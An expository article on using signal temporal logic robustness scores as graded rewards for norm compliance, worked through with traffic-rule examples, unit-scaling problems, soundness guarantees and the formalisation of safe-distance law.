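# Signal temporal logic robustness as a graded reward for norm compliance

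## What does it mean to score a norm instead of ruling on it?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating rules about measured quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car, the voltage in a circuit or the position of a robot arm. Given a rule in STL and a record of what happened, a computer can return a verdict on whether the behaviour kept the rule. It can also return a number, called the robustness degree or simply robustness, that is positive if the behaviour kept the rule and negative if it broke it. The size of the number is a distance from the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule. Engineers first used robustness to test circuits and control systems. Since 2015 researchers have also used it as a reward, the number that a learning agent receives for its behaviour and learns to increase.

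A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express speed limits and duties to keep a safe distance almost word for word. A graded score for these norms is appealing because most people would call 90 km/h in a 50 zone worse than 52, but the amount over the limit may not be the right measure of how much worse.

### Verdicts and degrees

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, use the inequality $x \le c$ to argue against relying on true/false verdicts alone. A value just above $c$ gets the same verdict as a value far above it. The same problem arises with deadlines. If something must happen within a set time, the verdict is the same whether it happens a moment late, much later or never.

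They wanted a number for practical reasons. Measurements contain noise, simulations contain numerical error, and engineers often have to guess the constants in their models. Engineers want to know when a system narrowly fails its requirement, because a small adjustment may be enough to fix it, and also when it only just passes. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compared two signals under the rule that a value which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfied the rule, but a little random noise was enough to make one of them fail. Robustness in this sense is the amount of disturbance a signal can take before its verdict changes, and it was not meant to measure blame or seriousness.

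For a learning agent, the advantage of a graded score is that it provides a direction for improvement. Suppose an agent learns to drive by trial and error in a 50 km/h zone and receives 1 for keeping to the limit and 0 for breaking it. It gets 0 whether it drives at 90, 70 or 52, so the reward gives it no direction in which to improve until it happens to drive at 50 or less. A score that rises as the excess shrinks provides that direction from the first attempt.

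A graded score also helps when nobody can keep the rule in full. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares an agent that maximises its probability of satisfying a rule with one that maximises its average robustness. If the rule is impossible to satisfy, every way of behaving has probability zero, and the first agent may settle on any of them. The second can still prefer smaller violations, because their robustness is less negative. For example, if another car cuts in so sharply that no manoeuvre can preserve a ten-metre gap, an agent trained only on whether it kept the rule has no reason to prefer a nine-metre gap to a two-metre one.

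### How STL states a rule

An STL formula applies to a signal, which is a record of measured quantities over time, such as a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle in front at each second. A signal that describes an agent's behaviour is also called a trajectory. The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality on the signal at one moment, such as "speed is at most 50 km/h". A predicate can combine several quantities. For example, the advice to stay two seconds behind the next car becomes $d - 2v \ge 0$, where $d$ is the gap in metres and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Each predicate has a margin, the signed distance of the measured quantity from its threshold, and the robustness degree combines these margins.

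*Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković) sets out the full grammar, in which signals may also carry true/false values, such as whether a light is green. The operators below join smaller formulas into larger ones. The subscript $[a,b]$ marks the time window from $a$ to $b$ seconds after the moment $t$ at which we evaluate the formula.

| Formula | True at time $t$ when | A traffic norm of this form |
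|---|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ (not) | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ | Do not be on the hard shoulder |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ (and) | both parts are true at $t$ | Keep to 50 km/h and stay 10 m behind the next car |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ (or) | at least one part is true at $t$ | Leave a cyclist 1.5 m of room or drive at 30 km/h or less |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true at every moment in the window | Stay under the roadworks limit for the next minute |
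| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true at one moment in the window, or more | Come to a halt at some point in the next five seconds |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ (until) | $\varphi_2$ is true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to then | Stay behind the stop line until the light is green |

A signal satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. The language needs only some of these operators, because the rest can be defined from them. "Eventually $\varphi$" is shorthand for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is shorthand for "not eventually not $\varphi$". "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" abbreviates $\neg\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$, so a rule about red lights is satisfied whenever the light is not red.

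Most realistic rules need nested operators. In Maler and Ničković's example from circuit design, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger fires, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. A stop-sign rule has a similar structure. Whenever a car reaches the sign, it must come to a standstill within a few seconds and stay still for, say, one second. This rule nests an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always". Maler and Ničković's version of the language also has operators that refer to the past, which suit norms such as having signalled before a turn.

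Everyday words do not always match STL's operators. In STL, "until" requires the awaited event to occur, and under Maler and Ničković's definition it must occur before the recording ends. A driver who correctly waits at a red light for the whole recording therefore violates the formula in the last row of the table. Adding "or stay behind the line throughout" fixes this, but someone has to notice that the addition is needed.

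### A car over five seconds

A small example shows how a verdict comes about. Over five seconds a car must always keep its speed $v$ at or below 50 km/h and its gap $d$ at or above 10 m. With one reading per second, starting at time 0, the rule is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,4]}\,(v \le 50 \;\wedge\; d \ge 10).$$

| Reading | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 46 | 48 | 53 | 49 | 47 |
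| Gap (m) | 14 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Both conditions hold? | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

At the third reading the car is too fast, though its gap is fine. At the fourth it has slowed down enough but is too close to the vehicle ahead. "Always" requires all five readings to pass, and only three do, so the formula is false and the car broke the rule. The verdict would have been the same if only one reading had failed, or if the car had driven at 120 km/h one metre behind the next vehicle for all five seconds.

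### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as its speed and gap, and chooses an action, such as braking or accelerating. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does.

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards along the whole trajectory, in which later rewards usually count for less:

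$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the same action can lead to different outcomes, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected (average) return.

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, shows what such an agent needs from its reward. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each time it acts, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

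$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence. The agent has every term on the right-hand side after one step, so it doesn't need to wait for the journey to end or remember how it began. This relies on the assumption, shared by most reinforcement learning, that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

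Temporal rules do not fit the assumption well. Whether a car past a junction has obeyed the stop sign depends on what it did before the junction, which its present speed and position do not show. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a related difficulty with deadlines. An agent that must visit a region before time runs out should head straight for it if one step remains, but may do something else first if it has plenty of time. The best action can therefore differ even when the agent's position is the same. In addition, the agent can compute its robustness only over a sufficiently long trajectory, whereas Q-learning needs a reward after every action.

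Researchers accept these complications partly because writing rewards by hand also causes problems. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it clears up and may therefore learn to make messes first. The designer wanted a clean office but rewarded the act of cleaning. With temporal logic, the designer writes the requirement itself as a formula, and the score is computed from it automatically.

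### From circuit testing to rewards

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, when he proposed linear temporal logic as a way to specify how a running program should behave. It can express the order of events but not the time between them. For example, it can require a red light to turn green eventually, but it cannot set a deadline. Later logics added time windows, and in 2004 Maler and Ničković created STL by adding inequalities on real-valued signals. They had in mind circuits that mix digital and analogue parts. Simulating a few nanoseconds of such a circuit's behaviour could take hours or days, and engineers often checked the results with hand-written scripts. An STL monitor automates this check. It examines one recorded behaviour at a time, so it can catch faults but cannot prove that a design has none.

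The graded reading came a few years later. Fainekos and Pappas introduced the robustness degree for finite sequences of timed readings, then extended it to continuous signals in 2009. In 2010, Donzé and Maler applied the idea to STL and added a measure of how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, credits these two pairs of researchers with defining and popularising the modern concept.

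In 2015, Jones and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise robustness in simulated robot navigation. Aksaray and colleagues adapted the objective to Q-learning the next year, and Li and colleagues applied a close relative of STL to continuous movement, including a real robot that learned to place a slice of bread in a toaster. The approach has since spread, but not all work on STL uses it. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds its rewards from an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and uses robustness only to evaluate the finished policies.

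### Two claims

Using robustness as a graded reward for norms rests on two claims that need different evidence. One is that the score trains agents well. Li and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and ended with better policies than agents trained on hand-written rewards. However, they judged the policies by robustness, which only their own agents had trained on. Bozkurt and colleagues object to maximising average robustness because a few very safe trajectories can make up for frequent violations. Under a 50 km/h limit, for example, a car that always drives at 49 has a robustness of 1 on every trip. A car that drives at 30 on half its trips and at 60 on the other half scores 20 and −10, so its average of 5 is higher even though it breaks the limit on half its trips. Experiments can determine how often this happens in practice.

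The other claim is that the score matches people's sense of how bad a breach is. Definitions of robustness tend to imply this through their wording. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) states that the magnitude of robustness "reflects the strength of satisfaction or violation", and Jones and colleagues write that a signal with a large negative score "strongly violates" the formula. These descriptions are correct as geometry, but the claim about people's judgement is a hypothesis that only evidence about people can test.

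Training on a robustness score could produce an agent that keeps every norm even if the score ranks breaches badly, so the agent's compliance doesn't show whether the ranking is sensible. The ranking matters when the agent cannot keep every norm and has to choose which one to break, and by how much.

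## How is the robustness degree computed, and what does it guarantee?

Computing a robustness degree takes almost the same steps as computing a verdict. Donzé and Maler write true as +1 and false as −1. "And" then becomes the minimum of its parts, "or" becomes the maximum, and "not" becomes a change of sign. Their robustness degree keeps these operations but replaces +1 and −1 with margins. This is the most common way to combine margins in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

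### From margins to a score

Every predicate can take the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the signal at time $t$ and $f$ is the predicate function. For "speed is at most 50 km/h", $f = 50 - v$. The robustness $\rho(\varphi, t)$ of a formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ follows from these rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) \ge 0,\; t) &= f(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\; t) &= \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\bigr) \\
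\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\; t) &= \max\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\bigr) \\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Bigl(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\; \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Bigr)
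\end{aligned}
$$

A formula's score is defined recursively from the scores of its parts, down to the predicates. The score of a trajectory is the formula's score at time 0.

A predicate's score is the margin by which it holds or fails at a given moment. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) defines the score of $v \le \varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon - v$ and the score of $v \ge \varepsilon$ as $v - \varepsilon$. A speed of 53 with a limit of 50 therefore scores −3, and a gap of 9 m with a minimum of 10 m scores −1. Negation reverses the sign, so a speed of 47 scores 3 for "at most 50" and −3 for "above 50".

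Two conditions joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, because one failed condition breaks the rule. If they are joined by "or", they get the higher score, since meeting either one is enough. For example, under the rule "leave a cyclist 1.5 m of room or drive at 30 km/h or less", a driver who passes at 25 km/h with 1 m of room scores −0.5 on room and 5 on speed, so the rule as a whole scores 5.

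"Always" works like an "and" over every moment in the window, so it returns the lowest score among them. "Eventually" works like an "or" over the same moments and returns the highest.

"Until" takes more steps to score. Suppose a driver must keep to 50 km/h until the car passes the sign at the end of roadworks, and must pass the sign within three seconds. For each moment in that window, we score the rule as if the restriction ended then, by taking the smaller of how far the car is past the sign at that moment and the lowest speed margin at any earlier reading. The formula's score is the largest of these values.

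| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed margin (km/h) | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Distance past the sign (m) | −22 | −9 | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest earlier speed margin | none | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Candidate score | −22 | −9 | 3 | −2 |

The best candidate is 3, at two seconds, so the driver kept the rule. The driver was already 2 km/h over the limit at that reading, but the car had passed the sign. Smith and Leahy's version of "until" also checks the speed at the moment of release and would score this drive −2. Their version also starts checking the speed only when the time window opens, whereas Donzé and Maler's starts at time $t$. With a window from five to ten seconds, a driver could speed for the first five seconds without affecting Smith and Leahy's score. Anyone who turns a legal "until" into a formula has to choose between these versions.

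We evaluate nested formulas from the inside out. For example, a simplified stop rule might require the speed to drop to 1 km/h or less at some point in the next three seconds and stay there for a second. With readings of 12, 4, 0.5, 0.8 and 6 km/h, the margins are −11, −3, 0.5, 0.2 and −5. The inner "always" takes the minimum of each margin and the next, which gives −11, −3, 0.2 and −5. The outer "eventually" takes the maximum of those, 0.2, so the car only just complied.

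The recording has to cover the whole window, because one that stops before a breach could otherwise get a good score for the part it contains. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) scores formal traffic rules with the same definition and notes that signals shorter than the window need a separate convention.

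### The five-second drive

The car from the previous section had to keep its speed at most 50 km/h and its gap at least 10 m for five readings. Its margins were as follows.

| Reading | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed margin (km/h) | 4 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gap margin (m) | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Smaller of the two | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The speed norm alone scores −3, and the gap norm alone scores −1. Their conjunction scores −3, the lowest number in the bottom row. The speed at the third reading determines this score, and changes to the other nine margins would not affect it unless one fell below −3.

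### The score depends on the units

Taking this minimum means comparing kilometres per hour with metres. If we measure speed in metres per second instead, the excess of 3 km/h becomes about 0.83 m/s, so the speed norm scores about −0.83 while the gap norm still scores −1. The conjunction's score therefore changes from −3 to −1, and it now comes from the gap norm. The car has still broken the rule, because multiplying a margin by a positive constant never changes its sign.

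The change of units can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one driver reaches 53 km/h but keeps a good distance, while another keeps to the speed limit but gets as close as 9 m to the car ahead. With speed in kilometres per hour, the driver who sped has the worse score (−3 against −1). With speed in metres per second, the driver who followed too closely has the worse score (−1 against −0.83).

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) traces this limitation to the standard definition of STL robustness. Each margin has the units of the quantity it compares, so a score that mixes units has no direct physical meaning. The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their rule required the cart to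 stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The score was the smaller of the two margins, so it could not exceed the cart's maximum margin of 0.1. With the cart exactly at the centre and the angle in degrees, the pole could lean to 11.9 degrees before its margin affected the score. With the angle in radians, the pole's margin would start to affect the score at about 6.3 degrees.

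A common remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value to remove the units. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* suggests using known operating bounds. The choice of reference value can still change which margin decides the score. If we divide by the thresholds, the excess speed is 6% of 50 km/h and the missing gap is 10% of 10 m, so the gap decides the score. If we divide by operating ranges of 120 km/h and 100 m, the results are 2.5% and 1%, so the speed decides it.

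A poor choice of scale can also make a safe result look marginal. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a requirement that a car stay below 50 for the first ten seconds or that its engine exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute within thirty. If the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000, the speed part scores 45 and the engine part −1,700, so the requirement scores 45. Dividing by 2,100, the highest margin either part could reach, gives about 0.02, which looks like a near failure even though the speed stays far below 50. Dividing by 50, the highest margin the speed part could reach, gives 0.9.

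For norms, the scale determines how different kinds of breach compare, such as how many metres of missing gap count as much as 1 km/h of excess speed. STL does not specify this scale.

### What the sign guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score is sound, meaning that the signal satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. The proof follows the structure of the formula. A predicate's margin has the right sign by definition. A minimum is positive only if all its inputs are positive, just as "and" is true only if all its parts are true. A maximum is positive only if at least one input is positive, which matches "or" in the same way. Negation reverses both the sign of the score and the truth value of the formula.

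A score of zero does not determine whether a formula is satisfied. At exactly 50 km/h, "at most 50" is true and "below 50" is false, but both score zero. Researchers settle such cases by convention. Kapoor and colleagues count zero as satisfaction, while *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires a positive score. Neither convention works for every formula. "At most 50" and its negation also both score zero at that speed, so the first convention would make both true and the second would make both false. This seldom matters with noisy measurements, but it can matter when an agent learns to drive exactly at the limit.

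### What the size guarantees

The size of the score is a margin within which the behaviour can change without changing the verdict. Donzé and Maler state that if a signal scores $r$, another signal gets the same verdict as long as the value of every predicate function stays within $|r|$ of its value for the original signal at every moment.

This works because taking a minimum or maximum cannot amplify a change. If every margin moves by less than 3, the lowest margin also moves by less than 3. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) establishes this for a single minimum or maximum, then extends it to whole formulas one operator at a time.

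In the five-second drive, the score of −3 guarantees that a violation remains if each speed changes by less than 3 km/h and each gap by less than 3 m. Such changes could bring the fourth gap up to 10 m, but the third speed would stay above 50 km/h. With speed in metres per second, the score is −1, which guarantees that a violation remains if each speed changes by less than 1 m/s and each gap by less than 1 m. These changes could bring the third speed down to the limit, but the fourth gap would stay below 10 m.

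Both guarantees are also about margins, which do not always change by the same amount as the signal. Under the two-second rule, $d - 2v \ge 0$, a car travelling at $v = 20$ m/s with a gap of $d = 30$ m scores −10. If it slows by 4 m/s and its gap grows by 4 m, it scores $34 - 32 = 2$ and complies, so a change of 4 in each quantity raises the score by 12. If we count 1 m and 1 m/s as equal steps, the straight-line distance from the car's original state to compliance is only about 4.5.

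Rewriting a predicate can inflate the margin further. The conditions $v \le 50$ and $v^2 \le 2500$ allow the same speeds, but at 53 km/h the margin is −3 for the first and −309 for the second.

Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by scoring each predicate with a signed distance, the distance from the current value to the nearest one at which the predicate's truth value changes. For a plain speed limit, this is the ordinary margin. For the two-second rule, it is $d - 2v$ divided by $\sqrt{5}$. With signed distances, the guarantee applies directly to the signal. The score is also a safe bound under the weaker condition that the predicate function never changes by more than the signal does. If neither condition holds, the score still has the right sign, but its size isn't a distance.

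### When the score understates the distance

Even when the predicates are scored by signed distance, the recursively computed score of a whole formula may not equal the signal's true distance from a change of verdict. Fainekos and Pappas measure the distance between two signals by their largest difference at any moment. The true distance is then the distance from a satisfying signal to the nearest violating one, or from a violating signal to the nearest satisfying one, with a minus sign in the second case. They call this true distance the "robustness degree" and the recursive value an "estimate", but later authors often use "robustness" for the recursive value.

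The recursive value is never larger in magnitude than the true distance. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) explains that researchers accept this possible underestimate because computing the full set of signals that satisfy a formula is generally hard, whereas the recursion uses only the signal at hand.

Fainekos and Pappas give an example in which the recursion underestimates how far a signal is from violating a rule. The signal stays at 0, and the rule requires it to be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1 at every moment. Each range gives a margin of 1, so the recursion returns 1. But the two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to violate the rule. In a more extreme example, the signal must be at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. No signal can break this rule, so the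 true distance is infinite, but the recursion returns 0 for the signal that stays at 0.

They also identify cases in which the two values agree. The recursion is exact for a signal that satisfies a formula made only of "and" and "always", and for a signal that violates one made only of "or" and "eventually", provided that negation applies only to single predicates. Many traffic norms have the "and" and "always" form, so their scores are exact when drivers comply, but the scores for breaches are not guaranteed to be exact. If a car is 3 km/h too fast and 4 m too close at the same moment, the conjunction scores −4, but the straight-line distance to compliance is 5 if we count 1 km/h and 1 m as equal steps.

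Conflicting norms produce a larger error. Suppose one sign sets a maximum of 50 km/h and another a minimum of 60. No speed satisfies both, so the true distance to compliance is infinite. Yet at 55 km/h the conjunction scores −5, which looks like a modest, correctable breach.

Two formulas with identical verdicts can therefore have different scores. In the example with overlapping ranges, writing the rule as "between −2 and 2" would raise the score from 1 to 2. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous driving situations from an international standard in temporal logic, reports a related problem with a formula for breaking the safe distance. The formula's robustness did not vary consistently with the distance between the vehicles, although it had seemed a natural measure of danger. A simplified formula shows how this can happen. "The other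 car is ahead of us and less than 10 m away" scores the smaller of $d$ and $10 - d$. At a gap of 5 m it scores 5, but at 1 m it scores only 1, although the danger has grown. The paper rewrites the original formula so that the scores vary more consistently with distance and the verdicts stay the same.

### What the worst moment leaves out

Suppose two cars must always stay within a limit of 50 km/h. One drives at 53 km/h for one second and the other for five, and both otherwise keep to the limit. Each has a robustness degree of −3, but adding up the excess at each one-second reading gives 3 for the first car and 15 for the second.

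A conjunction can hide a second breach in the same way. In the five-second drive, the gap at the fourth reading could shrink from 9 m to 7 m and the score would stay at −3, because the speed margin is already −3. A car that breaks ten norms by 3 each gets the same score as a car that breaks only one norm by 3.

Robustness can also give different compliant behaviours the same score. Lindemann and colleagues scored six routes for a robot that had to make two deliveries in a hospital while avoiding areas where people might be. One route entered a forbidden area and scored −0.15. Another narrowly avoided it and scored 0.01. The other four all scored 0.25, even though they were different routes.

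The guarantees still hold. The smallest margin is the right measure of tolerance to disturbance, and a second breach of the same size doesn't change it. Duration and repetition may well matter when judging how badly someone broke a norm, though how people combine several violations is an empirical question. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares the standard score with several alternatives, including one based on how long a violation lasts and one that combines duration with severity. Smooth approximations also let other moments influence the score, but they were designed mainly to make optimisation easier. The standard score's reliance on a single moment also affects trained agents' incentives.

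### Robustness in time

The scores so far measure distance in the signal's values. Donzé and Maler's second measure, temporal robustness, measures tolerance to shifts in time. They motivate it with three signals that must rise above zero at some point in a time window. One is positive for much of the window, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same ordinary robustness, but a slight delay would make only the third one fail.

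For a predicate $p$ at time $t$, temporal robustness comes in two versions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta^{+}(p,t) &= \chi(p,t)\cdot\max\{d \ge 0 : p \text{ keeps its truth value on } [t,\,t+d]\} \\
\theta^{-}(p,t) &= \chi(p,t)\cdot\max\{d \ge 0 : p \text{ keeps its truth value on } [t-d,\,t]\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\chi$ is +1 if the predicate is true and −1 if it is false. The forward-looking version, $\theta^{+}$, measures tolerance to events happening earlier, and the backward-looking version, $\theta^{-}$, measures tolerance to delay. Larger formulas combine these numbers with the same minimum, maximum and sign change as before.

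Suppose a bus must reach a stop within ten minutes, and it arrives after twelve. At minute 10 the bus is still two minutes away, so $\theta^{+}$ is −2. Every earlier minute gives a lower number, and "eventually" takes the highest, so the rule's score is −2, which matches the two minutes by which the bus was late. If the bus had instead arrived after nine minutes and waited, it would have been at the stop for one minute by the deadline. $\theta^{-}$ would then be 1 at minute 10, so the bus could have been delayed by any amount less than a minute and still met the deadline.

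Temporal and ordinary robustness can rank the same breaches in opposite orders. Suppose one bus breaks down 5 m short of the stop and arrives an hour late, while another is still 500 m away at the deadline but arrives a minute later. Their ordinary robustness, in metres, is −5 and −500, which makes the second bus look far worse, but their temporal robustness, in minutes, is −60 and −1. Passengers would presumably prefer the temporal measure, but distance would matter more for a rule about stopping before a level crossing.

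For an "always" rule, temporal robustness recovers some of the lost information about duration. A car that exceeds the limit for one unbroken second has a $\theta^{+}$ of −1, and a car that exceeds it for five has −5. But the result is the same whether the car was doing 53 or 120 km/h, and several separate one-second breaches still score −1. A single failure can also determine the score when tasks are joined by "and", as *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) illustrates with a signal that completes one task but fails another.

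Events may shift in time together or separately. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, call these shifts synchronous and asynchronous, and prove that a signal's tolerance to asynchronous shifts is never greater than its tolerance to synchronous ones. For example, suppose one train is at the station from minute 0 to minute 10 and another from minute 8 to minute 20, and the two must be there together at some point in the first 20 minutes. If both trains run equally late, they still meet this requirement with a delay of up to 12 minutes. If each can be late on its own, the requirement is guaranteed only for delays of up to 2 minutes, because the first train may leave on time at minute 10.

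Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of robustness by computing temporal robustness for a chosen margin. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, and a driver exceeds it for five consecutive seconds and is above 60 km/h for one of them. The temporal score is −5 at the limit and −1 with a tolerance of 10 km/h. Repeating this for every tolerance gives a curve that shows both how far over the limit the driver went and for how long. A reward has to be a single number, so a designer using this curve must still decide how many seconds at 53 km/h are as bad as one second at 65 km/h.

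## How does a norm get a margin?

Computing the robustness degree requires predicates that already have margins. A legal text usually states a duty in words, so someone has to choose the quantities, thresholds and scale first.

### From the statute to a formula

German traffic law requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes (translation used in Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*). The law states the required outcome but doesn't give a distance. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, finds that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic laws, doesn't give one either.

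Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned the duty into a formula for motorways. They drew on the statute, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and first wrote a precise version in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. A car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and takes up that distance, the car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it. For each other vehicle, the formula is

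$$\mathbf{G}\bigl(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe distance}\bigr),$$

$$\text{recent cut-in} = \mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\bigl(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\neg\,\text{cut-in}\bigr).$$

$\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some point in the last three seconds" and $\mathbf{P}$ means "at the previous time step". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening one step ago, so the second line is true for three seconds after a cut-in begins.

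The formula omits the statute's words "as a rule", which leave room for exceptions the statute does not list, and allows exactly one exception. Esterle and colleagues formalised the same paragraph with no exceptions, so under their version a driver breaks the rule as soon as someone else cuts in too closely.

### How much distance is safe

Maierhofer and colleagues compute the safe distance from the two cars' speeds:

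$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + v\,t_d.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle in front, $b$ and $b_f$ their respective maximum decelerations, and $t_d$ the reaction time. The first two terms give the difference between the braking distances, and the last term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

They set $b$ to 10 m/s², $b_f$ to 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 m. Esterle and colleagues assume a reaction time of one second, which would raise the safe distance to 32.1 m. A gap of 20 m therefore has a margin of 8.9 m with the shorter reaction time and −12.1 m with the longer one. The advice to stay two seconds behind would require 60 m.

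The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 5 m/s². With no reaction time, their braking distances are 45 m and 40 m, so an initial gap of 8 m should leave 3 m between them at rest. But they would collide while both were still moving. Rizaldi and colleagues derived the correct distance for such cases, which is 10 m here, and had a computer check every step of the proof. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder.

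They then checked their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept the safe distance throughout, and 78% kept to the speed limit.

### Predicates without a natural margin

The duty itself has an obvious margin, which is the gap minus the safe distance. "In front" also has one, the distance from one car's front bumper to the other's rear bumper. "Same lane" has no obvious margin because Maierhofer and colleagues list the lanes that each vehicle touches and check whether the lists overlap, which gives only yes or no. A cut-in combines such facts. The other vehicle must be touching more than one lane, including the car's own, and must be pointing towards the car's position in that lane.

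*Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, by Gressenbuch and Althoff, defines numbers for these predicates. The number for "same lane" is the distance a vehicle would have to move sideways to change whether the predicate is true. If two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, either would have to move 2.65 m to leave the lane completely, so "same lane" scores 2.65. The number for "touches only one lane" is the distance from the side of the car to the nearest lane boundary, here 0.85 m. The cut-in score combines these two distances with the sideways offset between the vehicles and the angle of the one cutting in, so its minimum compares metres with radians.

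The score for the start of a cut-in is the smaller of the cut-in score now and the negated cut-in score one step earlier. If the cut-in score rises from −0.02 to 0.04 in one step, the start scores 0.02. The start's score can never exceed half the change in the cut-in score over one time step, so recording twice as often would roughly halve it. During the three-second grace period, the start's score keeps the rule's score positive.

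### Putting the parts on one scale

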